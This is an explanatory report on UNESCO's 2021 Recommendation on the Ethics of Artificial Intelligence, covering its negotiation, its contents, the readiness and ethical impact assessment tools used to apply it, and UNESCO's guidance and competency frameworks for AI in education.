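# UNESCO and the global governance of AI ethics

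## How UNESCO's members agreed on the 2021 Recommendation, and what it says

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) was founded in 1945 and has its headquarters in Paris. Many people know it mainly for the World Heritage list, but it also writes international standards, including several on the ethics of science, in areas such as bioethics and climate change. On 23 November 2021 its 193 member states adopted a standard for artificial intelligence, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). It is voluntary and covers the whole life of an AI system, from research and design to use and disposal.

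UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, which handles bioethics, the ethics of technology and social policy, was responsible for the work. Gabriela Ramos ran the sector in 2021 as Assistant Director-General, under Director-General Audrey Azoulay.

A UNESCO recommendation is what lawyers call soft law. Unlike a convention, which is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, a recommendation needs no ratification and creates no legal duty to comply. Under UNESCO's Constitution, the General Conference, the meeting of all member states every two years, can adopt a recommendation by simple majority, while a convention needs two thirds. Governments must submit either kind of text to their own competent authorities within a year. In remarks reproduced in JURIST's *UN countries adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021), Azoulay described the arrangement as "giving States the responsibility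 to apply it at their level" and said UNESCO would ask members to report regularly on their progress.

### From the first studies to adoption

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of outside scholars that advises UNESCO, laid the groundwork. It published a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017 and a preliminary study on AI in 2019. Azoulay dated the start of the AI project to 2018, according to *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI*, a report by the news agency IPS. In March 2019 UNESCO held a conference in Paris on principles for AI. COMEST argued for going further because no global instrument covered the field. UNESCO repeated this finding in an account reproduced in *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, from the media researchers' association IAMCR. In November 2019, before drafting began, the General Conference told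 the Director-General to prepare such an instrument "in the form of a recommendation" for its next session, in 2021.

In March 2020, Azoulay appointed a group of 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They met online because of the pandemic and produced a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online consultation, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 more in workshops, and over 50,000 comments in all. The comments came from roughly 1,800 people and organisations.

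Forty-eight member states then sent written comments by the end of 2020, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working them into the text. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), the revised draft went to all members in March, and they were to send technical and legal experts to a special committee. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) is the best account of the committee's meeting. Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was the rapporteur, and Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait was the chair.

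The committee met online for a week in April and another in June. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and observers, including the United States, which was not a member at the time. In the first week, the delegates got through only a very small part of the text, although Al Mulla had already persuaded them to discuss only substantive amendments that mattered greatly to the country proposing them. He then moved the negotiations to a working group that met between the two sessions. Its 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The working group had no authority to make decisions, so the full committee went through its results paragraph by paragraph in June and approved most of them unchanged.

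The committee finished on 25 June. The text it approved, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), differs from the adopted version only in minor wording. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the adoption to a Thursday, when Azoulay presented the text to the press, but the Recommendation itself is dated Tuesday of that week.

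Although 193 states adopted the Recommendation, fewer took part in drafting it. Of these, 48 sent written comments beforehand, 102 joined the formal negotiation, and 70 joined the working group that did most of the bargaining.

### What is in the text

The adopted text, published as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 paragraphs and three layers. The top layer consists of four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". When the British delegation asked what the last value was based on, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

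Below the values come ten principles, meant to make them more concrete:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- governance that involves many parties and adapts over time

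The rest of the Recommendation, more than half of the document, makes requests of governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. The Recommendation deliberately gives no fixed definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would become outdated. It instead describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

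Much of this is too general for any government to fall foul of. A few paragraphs have more content, and paragraph 26 has the most. It governs the choice of whether to use AI for a task and which method to use. Three conditions apply:

1. The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
2. It should not infringe the values in the text, and in particular its use must not violate or abuse human rights.
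3. It should suit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations".

Under the Recommendation, a human should have the final word on decisions that are hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death. The same paragraph ends with the sentence that made the news: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring commonly means rating people on their general conduct and treating them according to the rating.

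The test for AI methods grew stricter during drafting. In May 2020, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) required only that a method avoid an "excessive" infringement of the values, and it had no scientific requirement. By September, the text had dropped the word "excessive" and added a scientific requirement. By June 2021, the test also covered the decision to use AI at all.

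A hypothetical welfare ministry wants software that gives every benefit claim a fraud score. Catching false claims is a legitimate aim, but if a simple check against tax records would catch nearly as many, software that also draws on claimants' phone data and social contacts looks disproportionate and fails the first condition. Under the second, the ministry would have to find out whether the software mostly flags people from one ethnic group or disabled people. The third would rule out, for example, a module meant to detect lies from a person's voice, unless good research supported it. A family that loses its benefit may also lose its home, which is hard to reverse, so an official, not the software, should decide. If the ministry began to score citizens on their general behaviour, that would be social scoring.

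This is more useful as a list of questions than as a rule. If the software flags 3,000 out of 100,000 claims and 1,000 of the flagged claims turn out to be false, the other 2,000 households have been investigated needlessly. Paragraph 26 contains no threshold for judging whether that is proportional, and paragraph 11 leaves conflicts between values to "a contextual assessment". The ministry that wants the software will often make that assessment, although paragraph 53 calls for external review.

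Other paragraphs would help the claimant more directly. Under paragraph 38, people should know when an algorithm has made or informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights or freedoms, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct the result. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that a person or existing legal entity can be held ethically and legally responsible at every stage of an AI system's life. Paragraph 36 allows humans to hand over control in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility and "as a rule" should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Paragraph 62 lists welfare among the sensitive uses whose effects an outside authority should monitor.

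Under paragraph 68, AI systems should not receive legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, owe money and stand trial. If software had that status, its maker or owner could claim that the software was at fault.

### Who wanted what

Geingos named countries when they asked to be named, so her report records the dissenters more than the majority. Russia and Iran appear most often.

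Russia's most visible success is in the operative clause, where members now apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already clear, but they accepted the wording. Russia and Iran failed to change paragraph 65, under which governments take local customs and religious traditions into account "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Both countries wanted to delete "precedence", and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The rest of the committee kept both because it considered the balance between them too delicate to change. Russia separately reserved its position on UNESCO's tools for assessing countries and systems.

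Iran asked several times for language against "unilateral coercive measures", the diplomatic term for sanctions that a state imposes without UN authority. It got the phrase "including through multilateralism" in the preamble instead.

Japan objected to ruling out legal personality for AI, since there was no international consensus and the question might matter later, but the paragraph stayed as it was. The United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the privacy wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. The adopted wording is a broader promise to respect, protect and promote privacy throughout an AI system's life. Singapore also worried about a sentence under which serious threats to human rights may require the sharing of code or datasets. The text doesn't specify who would receive them, and Singapore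 saw risks to privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

A comparison of the September 2020 draft with the adopted text brings out changes that the named objections do not cover.

| Subject | September 2020 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| How states apply it | "apply the provisions" | the same, "on a voluntary basis" |
| Issues that AI raises (paragraph 2) | "weaponization" | "security and policing" and "dual use" |
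| Social scoring and mass surveillance (paragraph 26) | absent | "should not be used" |
| Human decision required (paragraph 26) | life and death | life and death, or hard to reverse |
| Learning that an algorithm decided (paragraph 38) | a "right to be aware" | people "should be fully informed" |
| Review by a member of staff (paragraph 38) | absent | present |
| Listed grounds of discrimination (paragraph 13) | include sexual orientation and gender identity | omit both, end with "any other grounds" |
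| International legal framework for cooperation | states should develop one | absent |

Geingos explained some of these changes. The "right to be aware" was removed because some members would recognise only the rights already in the Universal Declaration, and the committee agreed to drop the word "right" for everything in dispute except privacy. The list of grounds for discrimination held up the talks from April to June, but she did not record who objected to which item. She gave no reason for replacing "weaponization" with "dual use", a vaguer term for technology with both civilian and military applications, and the published record does not indicate who wanted the change.

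The members removed a right and a call for an international legal framework, but they also added the sentence on surveillance, the review of decisions and the precedence of human rights.

### Is mass surveillance banned?

Several news outlets reported that the Recommendation bans some uses of AI. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* used the word "bans" in its headline. The word was UNESCO's own. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted a UNESCO statement that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Ramos told reporters that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights.

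The Recommendation says that AI systems "should" not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is weaker than a ban. Earlier, the same paragraph uses "must" about violations of human rights. The text defines neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance", so a government can endorse the sentence and deny that it covers its own cameras. The policy chapters don't ask states to outlaw either practice. The closest they come is paragraph 57, which says public authorities should assess their own systems and prohibit any use that would breach their human rights obligations. The whole document is voluntary.

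The South China Morning Post cited research by Comparitech that placed 16 of the world's 20 most surveilled cities in China, one of the UNESCO members that agreed to the Recommendation. IPS noted that the membership includes states known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents, and UNESCO officials conceded that there had been "difficult conversations". Geingos recorded no proposer of the surveillance sentence and no objection to it. Perhaps no member minded the sentence much because it required so little of them.

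The new language still has some value. Global Partners Digital, a London group that works on human rights and technology policy, had followed the talks critically from the start. Its review, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (August 2021), welcomed the language, partly because it matched efforts then under way in the European Union to prohibit the most dangerous uses. Because every member has adopted it, campaigners and courts can quote it to a government. It falls well short of a prohibition, but before 2021 they had no such language from a UN body of this breadth.

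### The argument over soft law

Journalists at the launch raised the obvious objection that nothing happens to a state that ignores the Recommendation. According to IPS, officials answered that members realise the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, which does not really answer the objection.

In an April 2021 post, Global Partners Digital objected that human rights law already covers most of what people fear from AI, such as discrimination and intrusions on privacy, and that much of this law is binding. The group argued that a new set of "ethical" standards implies this law is not enough and gives governments something softer to cite instead. It also complained that the around 100 policy recommendations were in no order of priority, with impact assessments and human oversight lost among advice on museums and training for artists.

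Some delegations shared the worry about ethics and law and proposed amendments to the preamble. Many others objected that the amendments changed the paragraph's meaning. The members still insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law at the top and ethics as guidance for a fast-moving technology. By August, Global Partners Digital thought the text was much better on this point. It still objected to undefined terms such as "just" societies, and it wanted human oversight of any AI decision that may have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. The adopted paragraph 26 partly meets that request with its clause on decisions that are hard to reverse. The clause might not cover a refusal of benefits that the claimant can overturn on appeal.

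The better defence of soft law is that near-universal agreement required it. A treaty would probably have had fewer parties and blander clauses. Azoulay recalled that many had thought common ground among 193 states "extremely hard if not impossible", and Geingos's report supports this. Although the text was not binding, Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis" and still recorded a reservation that it might have difficulty implementing parts of it. Russia seems unlikely to have ratified a binding text with the same contents. Members also used the text's non-binding status to argue against weakening its wording. When Russia and Iran asked to make open data subject to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was not binding. Delegates resisted diluting the passage on business for the same reason, citing the newly added "voluntary basis".

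The General Conference asked for a recommendation in 2019, and the negotiators never tested how many states would have accepted a binding text. Fewer would probably have agreed to one, but that explains only why the Recommendation is voluntary. The negotiating record cannot show whether governments act on it.

UNESCO's members were satisfied enough with the recommendation format to use it again for neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter nervous system activity. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission for UNESCO, reports that they adopted a recommendation on its ethics at the General Conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and that it took effect on 12 November 2025.

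## How countries and companies are meant to apply the Recommendation

After members agreed on the voluntary Recommendation, UNESCO's staff had to persuade governments to use it. The text called for a readiness assessment, in which a team examines how well a country can handle AI, and an ethical impact assessment, in which officials examine a single AI system. UNESCO launched both tools in Prague on 13 December 2022 and promised in a brochure that they would "ensure real change on the ground".

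### The readiness assessment

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is the manual for assessing countries. UNESCO's staff wrote the assessment questions with more than 20 outside experts. A country can ask for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices can pick a candidate. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians, because ministries will have to provide information, and sets up a national team. Ideally, its members come from several ministries, universities, civil society, business, the field office and the country's national commission for UNESCO. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and compiles the answers. Where money is short, one consultant may serve several countries.

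After a launch event and some training, the team fills in the questionnaire. It can hold a workshop halfway through to discuss what is missing, and it presents a draft at a closing workshop. The final report describes where the country stands in five areas and includes a roadmap listing the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report, and the country can ask for a new assessment later.

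Donors pay for much of this. In a submission to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO (2025) listed projects funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation in 15 countries, by Japan in 24 and by the European Commission in 18. If no country appears twice, these donors support projects in 57 of the 70 or so countries involved. Outside money probably helps explain why so many poorer countries have volunteered.

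The table gives a sample of what the team looks into, with one finding that UNESCO reported for each area.

| Area | What the team looks into | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy, data protection, public purchasing, redress | Chile: ministries coordinated poorly on data |
| Social and cultural | inclusion, public trust, environment, health, culture | Senegal: women are fewer than 30% of science and technology students |
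| Scientific and educational | research, AI courses, skills | South Africa: 15% of people have basic computing skills, against roughly 44% worldwide |
| Economic | jobs, investment, output | Indonesia: 9 million more technology workers needed by 2030 |
| Technical | electricity, internet access, data centres, official statistics | Kenya: 17% of rural people are connected, against 44% in towns |

Most of these findings are about development more than ethics, and the team can copy many of the numbers from public databases. The follow-up questions on law are more original and go beyond whether a policy document exists. If a country has an AI strategy, the team must find out whether it has a budget, whether anyone has tested its effects, and whether it requires impact assessments before certain uses. The team also asks whether the government tells people when AI profiles them or makes decisions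 about them in public services, which is close to what paragraph 38 of the Recommendation calls for.

The assessment's weak point is its independence, because officials from the government under review sit on the team and UNESCO draws up the roadmap in consultation with that government. How much this matters depends on the country. In India, the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner and the work drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). In El Salvador, UNESCO worked with the national AI agency, and the resulting report credits the country's legal and institutional framework with improving its position in regional indicators, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

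Russia entered a reservation about these tools in 2021 because it believed that evaluation is not UNESCO's job. As a compromise, paragraph 49 offers the assessment only to "interested Member States", so a government with something to hide can stay out. UNESCO also says that it does not aim to rank countries, though it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics. Russia still kept its reservation.

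### Bangladesh's assessment and its aftermath

Bangladesh's report came out in Dhaka on 20 November 2025, according to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025). The government's Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division presented the report jointly with its digital services programme, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. It covers the country's institutional, legal, social and technical preparedness for AI, according to The New Nation's *Nat’l AI based report launched*.

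Zulkarin Jahangir, in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*, gives a blunt reading of the results. Jahangir teaches at North South University and belongs to UNESCO's own network of experts, so this is not a hostile outsider. The main gaps are these:

- **Data:** Bangladesh does badly on the availability of data, on open data, and on whether one ministry's systems can work with another's.
- **Access and skills:** There is more than one mobile subscription per person, but less than half the population makes meaningful use of the internet. AI education is scarce and mostly urban.
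- **Government:** The AI policy was still a draft, cybersecurity was weak, ministries coordinated only now and then, and trust in public digital systems was falling.
- **Language:** The country has not built open datasets in Bangla on a large scale, let alone in its minority languages.

According to the Internet Society's *Country Reports*, about 44% of Bangladeshis use the internet. The share is 69% in cities and 36% in the countryside, and 52% among men and 37% among women. A digital welfare service would therefore miss many of the people who need it most.

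The worst finding concerns repeated leaks of identity, health and education records. By Jahangir's account, the assessment found that no institution had meaningfully changed its procedures, staffing or oversight as a result. Jahangir therefore calls for state datasets that people can inspect and contest when algorithms use them, a setting for small and reversible experiments, domestic computing capacity, and AI in local languages, rather than a new policy, strategy or task force.

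The government continued to work on its policy. In The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*, Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the government's special assistant for telecommunications, said that the draft addressed risks highlighted in UNESCO's assessment, including gaps in data protection and cybersecurity, and that new legislation was already dealing with many of them. In late December the ICT secretary promised that the policy would be finished before the coming election, according to DigiBangla Tech News' *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025). DigiBangla Tech News' *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* reports that a month later the ministry released a draft for comment, which cites the Recommendation alongside several other international texts.

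Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment* is sceptical of that draft, for good reason. The draft relies throughout on a national authority that was not yet operating, and the planned oversight committee needed an act of parliament that nobody had written. The country had also drafted an AI strategy with detailed roadmaps in 2019 and 2020, but carried out almost none of it. The assessment's clearest effect was on the draft policy, and The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy* (2026) reports that a new government was still working on it in July 2026, eight months after the assessment.

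### How many countries have taken part

UNESCO usually counts the countries where an assessment is under way or complete. There were 58 in September 2024, according to slides from the Asian Development Bank (ADB, 2024). By November 2025, UNESCO was citing "over 70 countries" and 28 assessments in Africa.

The figure of "over 70 countries" covers only those that agreed to be studied, so it doesn't show how many apply the Recommendation. Fewer countries have finished reports. Chile's was an early one (UNESCO, *Chile*, 2023), and Bangladesh, India and El Salvador also have theirs. In its 2025 submission, UNESCO did not say how many reports were finished or how many recommendations governments had put into law.

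### The ethical impact assessment

The ethical impact assessment is a questionnaire for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. According to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), officials should start before they invite bids, while they can still decide that they don't need AI. They can send the technical questions to bidders and use the answers to choose a supplier and write the contract. Once the system is running, they should return to the form at regular intervals.

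The hypothetical welfare ministry would first describe its fraud software and explain why it preferred AI to a method without algorithms, such as the check against tax records. It would state whether it or anyone else could use the software for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether the effects would be hard to reverse. It would also name the person with the final say and plan how to consult claimants. If the Recommendation rules out the project's purpose, or if AI is out of proportion to the aim, the ministry should not go on to the rest of the form.

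In this part, UNESCO says the Recommendation "prohibits" social scoring and mass surveillance, which is stronger than the Recommendation's own "should not". Elsewhere the form is weaker than the Recommendation. It quotes paragraph 26 as requiring "rigorous foundations", leaving out the word "scientific", and its section on proportionality has no question about the scientific evidence for a method. Later questions about testing might still reveal that a voice-based lie detector doesn't work, but only if the ministry were looking for the problem.

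The longer second part goes through the Recommendation's principles. For each possible harm, the ministry rates the gravity on a four-step scale from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic". It also records who would suffer and for how long, how likely the harm is, and how far it could be remedied. For claimants the software wrongly flags, it might enter "serious", a high likelihood, and a low chance of remedy if families lose their homes. It must then propose further safeguards, describe the extreme cases in which it would stop the system at once, and set a time limit for redress in other cases.

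The ministry decides what to do if the answers are bad. UNESCO presents the questionnaire as a chance for officials to reflect. It encourages governments to publish the completed questionnaire but can't make them. A country could make the questionnaire enforceable by writing it into its purchasing rules and having a regulator review the answers.

UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a Chilean university laboratory, have tested the method in Latin America. *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, an AI-assisted case study from Apolitical, a platform for public servants, describes the trials. The city of Bogotá assessed Chatico, its chatbot for citizens. Five public bodies in Peru used the form on systems in areas such as farming, energy regulation and education. In Paraguay, the private firm Excelsis used it on a chatbot for company data. Teams typically needed one or two half-day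 sessions.

Participants said they had looked at things they had never examined before, and in Bogotá the exercise raised doubts about how the city managed citizens' data and whether its governance was sufficient. They also wanted plainer language and an online version with separate modules, and UNESCO says it is revising the questionnaire in response. There is no published record of what the institutions then changed in their systems, so the best-documented effect of the pilots is on the questionnaire. A day of discussion is a reasonable start for assessing a chatbot, but it would not be enough to find out whether a fraud score discriminates among 100,000 claimants.

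### Reports, advisers and pledges

UNESCO's other measures rely even more on goodwill. Each government writes its own periodic report on how it has applied the Recommendation, so a state that has done little can report mostly on its plans.

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory is an online platform for the country assessments and research. According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, it includes country profiles and statistics on AI incidents, investment and patents. Campaigners can use it to compare governments, but ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes the Observatory's purpose as sharing information and helping countries learn from each other, which does not include inspecting them.

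AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, the network to which Jahangir belongs, began in February 2024 and had more than 100 experts from over 30 countries by late 2025. Its members advise governments on request and help with the two tools. Advisers invited by a government are badly placed to police it, although Jahangir's article shows that they can still speak freely in public.

UNESCO has issued guidelines on AI for courts and supports training for the people who work in them. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay now has a regulation requiring disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. The regulation is in line with UNESCO's guidelines, and technical cooperation, including training, supported its introduction. Paraguay's courts are in a position to enforce it, although UNESCO can't.

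Governments have also signed regional declarations in Santiago and Montevideo, for Latin America and the Caribbean, and in Windhoek, for southern Africa. These are political statements, and no outside body checks whether the signatories keep to them. The Latin American *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024) comes closest to providing a check, with plans for annual reports on the region's progress using tools that include both of UNESCO's assessments. These reports could show which governments had used the tools, but would be less helpful for judging whether they had followed the advice.

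Microsoft, Mastercard and other companies committed to the Recommendation in February 2024, around the time of the Global Forum in Kranj, Slovenia. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers the pledge in one sentence, taken from remarks by Gabriela Ramos, and mentions no checks on whether companies keep it. UNESCO also runs a Business Council, a peer network where companies exchange experience, but it has no supervisory role.

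Since then, UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation have collected evidence on a wider range of companies. In their report, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The report concludes that the central problem is no longer awareness but implementation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. Because these percentages cover the whole sample, they don't show whether Microsoft or Mastercard kept its commitments, which would require examining each signatory individually.

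### Has much changed?

The criticism that governments have done little to implement the Recommendation seems about right for laws but too harsh for preparatory work. Schismenos (2026) makes the broadest version of this criticism in *The path of digital barbarism?*, which looks back after five years and contrasts the Recommendation's goals with a race for dominance between states, the rising water and energy use of data centres, and AI models trained on fewer than 5% of the world's languages. Schismenos argues that the race was guaranteed because the Recommendation was voluntary.

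This is a hard standard for any UN text to meet. Data centres would probably have multiplied under a binding treaty too, unless the treaty had limited them. Schismenos doesn't examine any country's readiness assessment or the laws that followed, so the essay is better evidence that the world has moved away from the Recommendation's goals than that governments ignored its advice.

In February 2024, more than two years after the Recommendation was adopted, more than 80 representatives of national commissions for UNESCO met online to share their experiences. The organisers had chosen five countries as examples of good practice. Austria had an advisory board, Rwanda had held a workshop, Bahrain was working on guidelines for schools and the Philippines was preparing for its assessment. Only Colombia described national strategies and policies that already included the Recommendation.

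The independent *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on 38 indicators, many of which correspond to principles in the Recommendation, such as human oversight and transparency. It uses evidence of government initiatives as well as written policies. It also deducts points when a government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, and links this penalty to the principle that contains the sentence on mass surveillance. Losing points can damage a government's reputation, a risk that UNESCO's own tools avoid because they do not rank countries.

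The index still can't show what the Recommendation achieved. It has no indicator for two of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas, health and international cooperation. More importantly, a country with a good score may have taken its rules from the European Union or its own courts rather than from UNESCO.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, found about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025. They described separate AI legislation on the continent as at an early stage, and Nigeria and Kenya had bills pending. By a rough comparison, more than half of the 28 African countries in UNESCO's assessments, including South Africa, had no strategy or draft on that list. This is partly because an assessment is supposed to come before a strategy. Kenya and Senegal have both an assessment and a strategy or draft, but that alone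 doesn't establish which came first or whether one led to the other.

Chile's Framework Law on Cybersecurity is the strongest candidate for a law that came out of an assessment. Chile's assessment report recommended prioritizing laws on data protection and cybersecurity, according to Índice Latam, the website of a Latin American AI index. Chile later passed the framework law and set up a national agency to oversee public and private institutions. UNESCO lists the law among the steps Chile took "after conducting the RAM", or readiness assessment.

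This evidence shows only that action came after the assessment, not that the assessment caused it. Countries have many reasons to pass cybersecurity laws, and advice to prioritise a subject may mean that it was already on the agenda. Chile's work on open data, including a technical standard for public bodies and a relaunched national portal, fits the assessment more closely, because poor data sharing between ministries was one of its main findings. Even for this work, UNESCO cites no minister or legislator who acted because of the report.

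## UNESCO's guidance on AI in schools and its studies of AI products

UNESCO's influence is easier to trace in education than in Chile's cybersecurity law, which it may not have affected at all. Several governments have written national education documents with UNESCO's help. Its work on AI in schools also began before the Recommendation existed.

### From Beijing to ChatGPT

In May 2019 UNESCO and the Chinese government held a conference in Beijing, where delegates from about 100 countries agreed on the Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education. It was a statement by the delegates, so it had less standing than a text from UNESCO's General Conference. The delegates wanted fair access to AI in schools, training in the skills to live and work with it, and transparent use of pupils' data. They also agreed that machines cannot replace teachers.

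Two years later, Fengchun Miao, who leads UNESCO's unit for technology and AI in education, and three co-authors published *AI and education: Guidance for policy-makers* (2021), a handbook for ministries. It explained the technology and advised governments to make room in the curriculum for pupils to explore AI.

Both texts assumed that a school or ministry would choose the software. That was no longer true after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because a pupil with a phone could produce an essay without the school buying anything. UNESCO convened education ministers to discuss generative AI in May 2023. In September it published the *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research*, by Miao and Wayne Holmes of University College London (UCL). The guidance builds on the Recommendation and the Beijing Consensus.

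The guidance sets out seven steps for governments:

1. Adopt data protection law.
2. Fund a national AI strategy.
3. Write specific rules on the ethics of AI.
4. Apply or adjust copyright law to cover AI output.
5. Regulate generative AI itself.
6. Train teachers and researchers to use it.
7. Keep reviewing its long-term effects.

Most of these are jobs for a whole government, and an education minister can do little about copyright.

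Under UNESCO's guidance, providers of AI tools should take responsibility for the data and models they use, label AI-generated content, disclose their products' limits and handle complaints. Schools and universities should check that a tool is safe, suits the pupils' age and serves a teaching purpose before they adopt it. This check applies the proportionality test in paragraph 26 of the Recommendation to education, and it has the same weakness. Head teachers cannot audit a language model, so they depend on a ministry or regulator to do so first.

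### Why 13?

The guidance's proposed minimum age of 13 got most of the attention, including the headline of Euronews' *First guide on AI in education recommends 13 years as minimum age* (2023). Miao and Holmes proposed it for children's independent conversations with chatbots, so a teacher could still demonstrate one to a class of ten-year-olds. GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, described it more broadly as a limit on AI tools "in the classroom".

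UNESCO gave two main reasons for limiting children's use of AI tools. First, companies had designed most of these tools for adults, and children who used them alone risked seeing unsuitable content or being manipulated. Second, nobody yet knew much about the tools' effects.

These are good reasons for an age limit, but they don't explain why it is 13. Miao and Holmes traced that age to a 1998 American privacy law, which requires parental consent before online services collect data from children under 13. They noted that many commentators think 13 is too young and that the European Union's default age for similar consent is 16. They treated 13 as a minimum and left each country to debate the right age.

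OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT already required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, so a country that adopted UNESCO's minimum age would have changed little in the formal rules. Enforcement is the more demanding part of the proposal, under which governments should decide whether a child's statement of their age is enough proof and what providers must do to check it.

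### The competency frameworks

In September 2024 UNESCO published two AI competency frameworks, one for students and one for teachers. They are meant as models for ministries to use when writing their own curricula and training courses. The student framework has four dimensions, each with three levels of progression, for a total of 12 competencies. Miao's 2026 slides, *Human-centred AI competency development*, list them as follows.

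| Dimension | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | know that people direct and control AI | know who must answer for decisions made with AI | act as a critical citizen where AI is common |
| Ethics | recognise dilemmas and the main principles | use AI safely and within local rules | build ethics into a system from the start |
| Techniques and applications | know how data and algorithms produce a model | work with data and write programs | make or adapt a tool |
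| System design | decide whether a problem needs AI | plan and build a system's architecture | test, improve or shut down the system |

The teacher framework has 15 competencies, covering five dimensions at three levels. Two dimensions, the human-centred mindset and the ethics of AI, also appear in the student version. A third combines foundations and applications, and the other two, teaching methods and professional development, are added for teachers. The "acquire" level is for all teachers, while "deepen" and "create" are for more experienced ones.

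The bottom row of the table is the most concrete. Suppose a class wants to reduce waste in the school canteen by predicting how many pupils will eat there. At the first level, the pupils learn to ask when AI should not be used, since a sign-up sheet may be enough. If it isn't, they define the problem and work out what data and computing power a prediction would need. At the second, they learn how the parts of an AI system fit together, and plan and build one, perhaps from attendance records and old menus. At the third, they criticise what they have built. If the system keeps ordering too few meals for pupils with special diets, they should be able to improve it, reconfigure it or shut it down.

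This sequence is sensible and begins with the question UNESCO wants ministries to ask before they buy software, but it is also ambitious. In Miao's slides, the second level is the standard all pupils should reach by the time they leave school, and the third is reserved for electives. In many countries that would mean teaching system architecture in schools that lack a reliable internet connection. UNESCO's suggestions include "unplugged" lessons, which need no computer, but these suit the first level much better than the second.

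In the slides, Miao describes teachers' competence as necessary but not sufficient for using AI well, and lists overwork, missing guidance and old equipment as barriers. Ministries are supposed to weigh AI against their other priorities before promoting it to teachers.

### How many countries teach AI

The frameworks had a small base to build on. UNESCO's *K-12 AI curricula* (2022) surveyed AI teaching from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. UNESCO wrote to 193 member states, but only 51 replied, and 29 countries and one territory completed the questionnaire. It then excluded any curriculum that lacked specific learning outcomes on AI, government endorsement or enough information to analyse.

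Eleven countries had a government-endorsed AI curriculum in use: Armenia, Austria, Belgium, China, India, Kuwait, Portugal, Qatar, Serbia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Belgium's covered only the French-speaking community. Four more countries were developing curricula.

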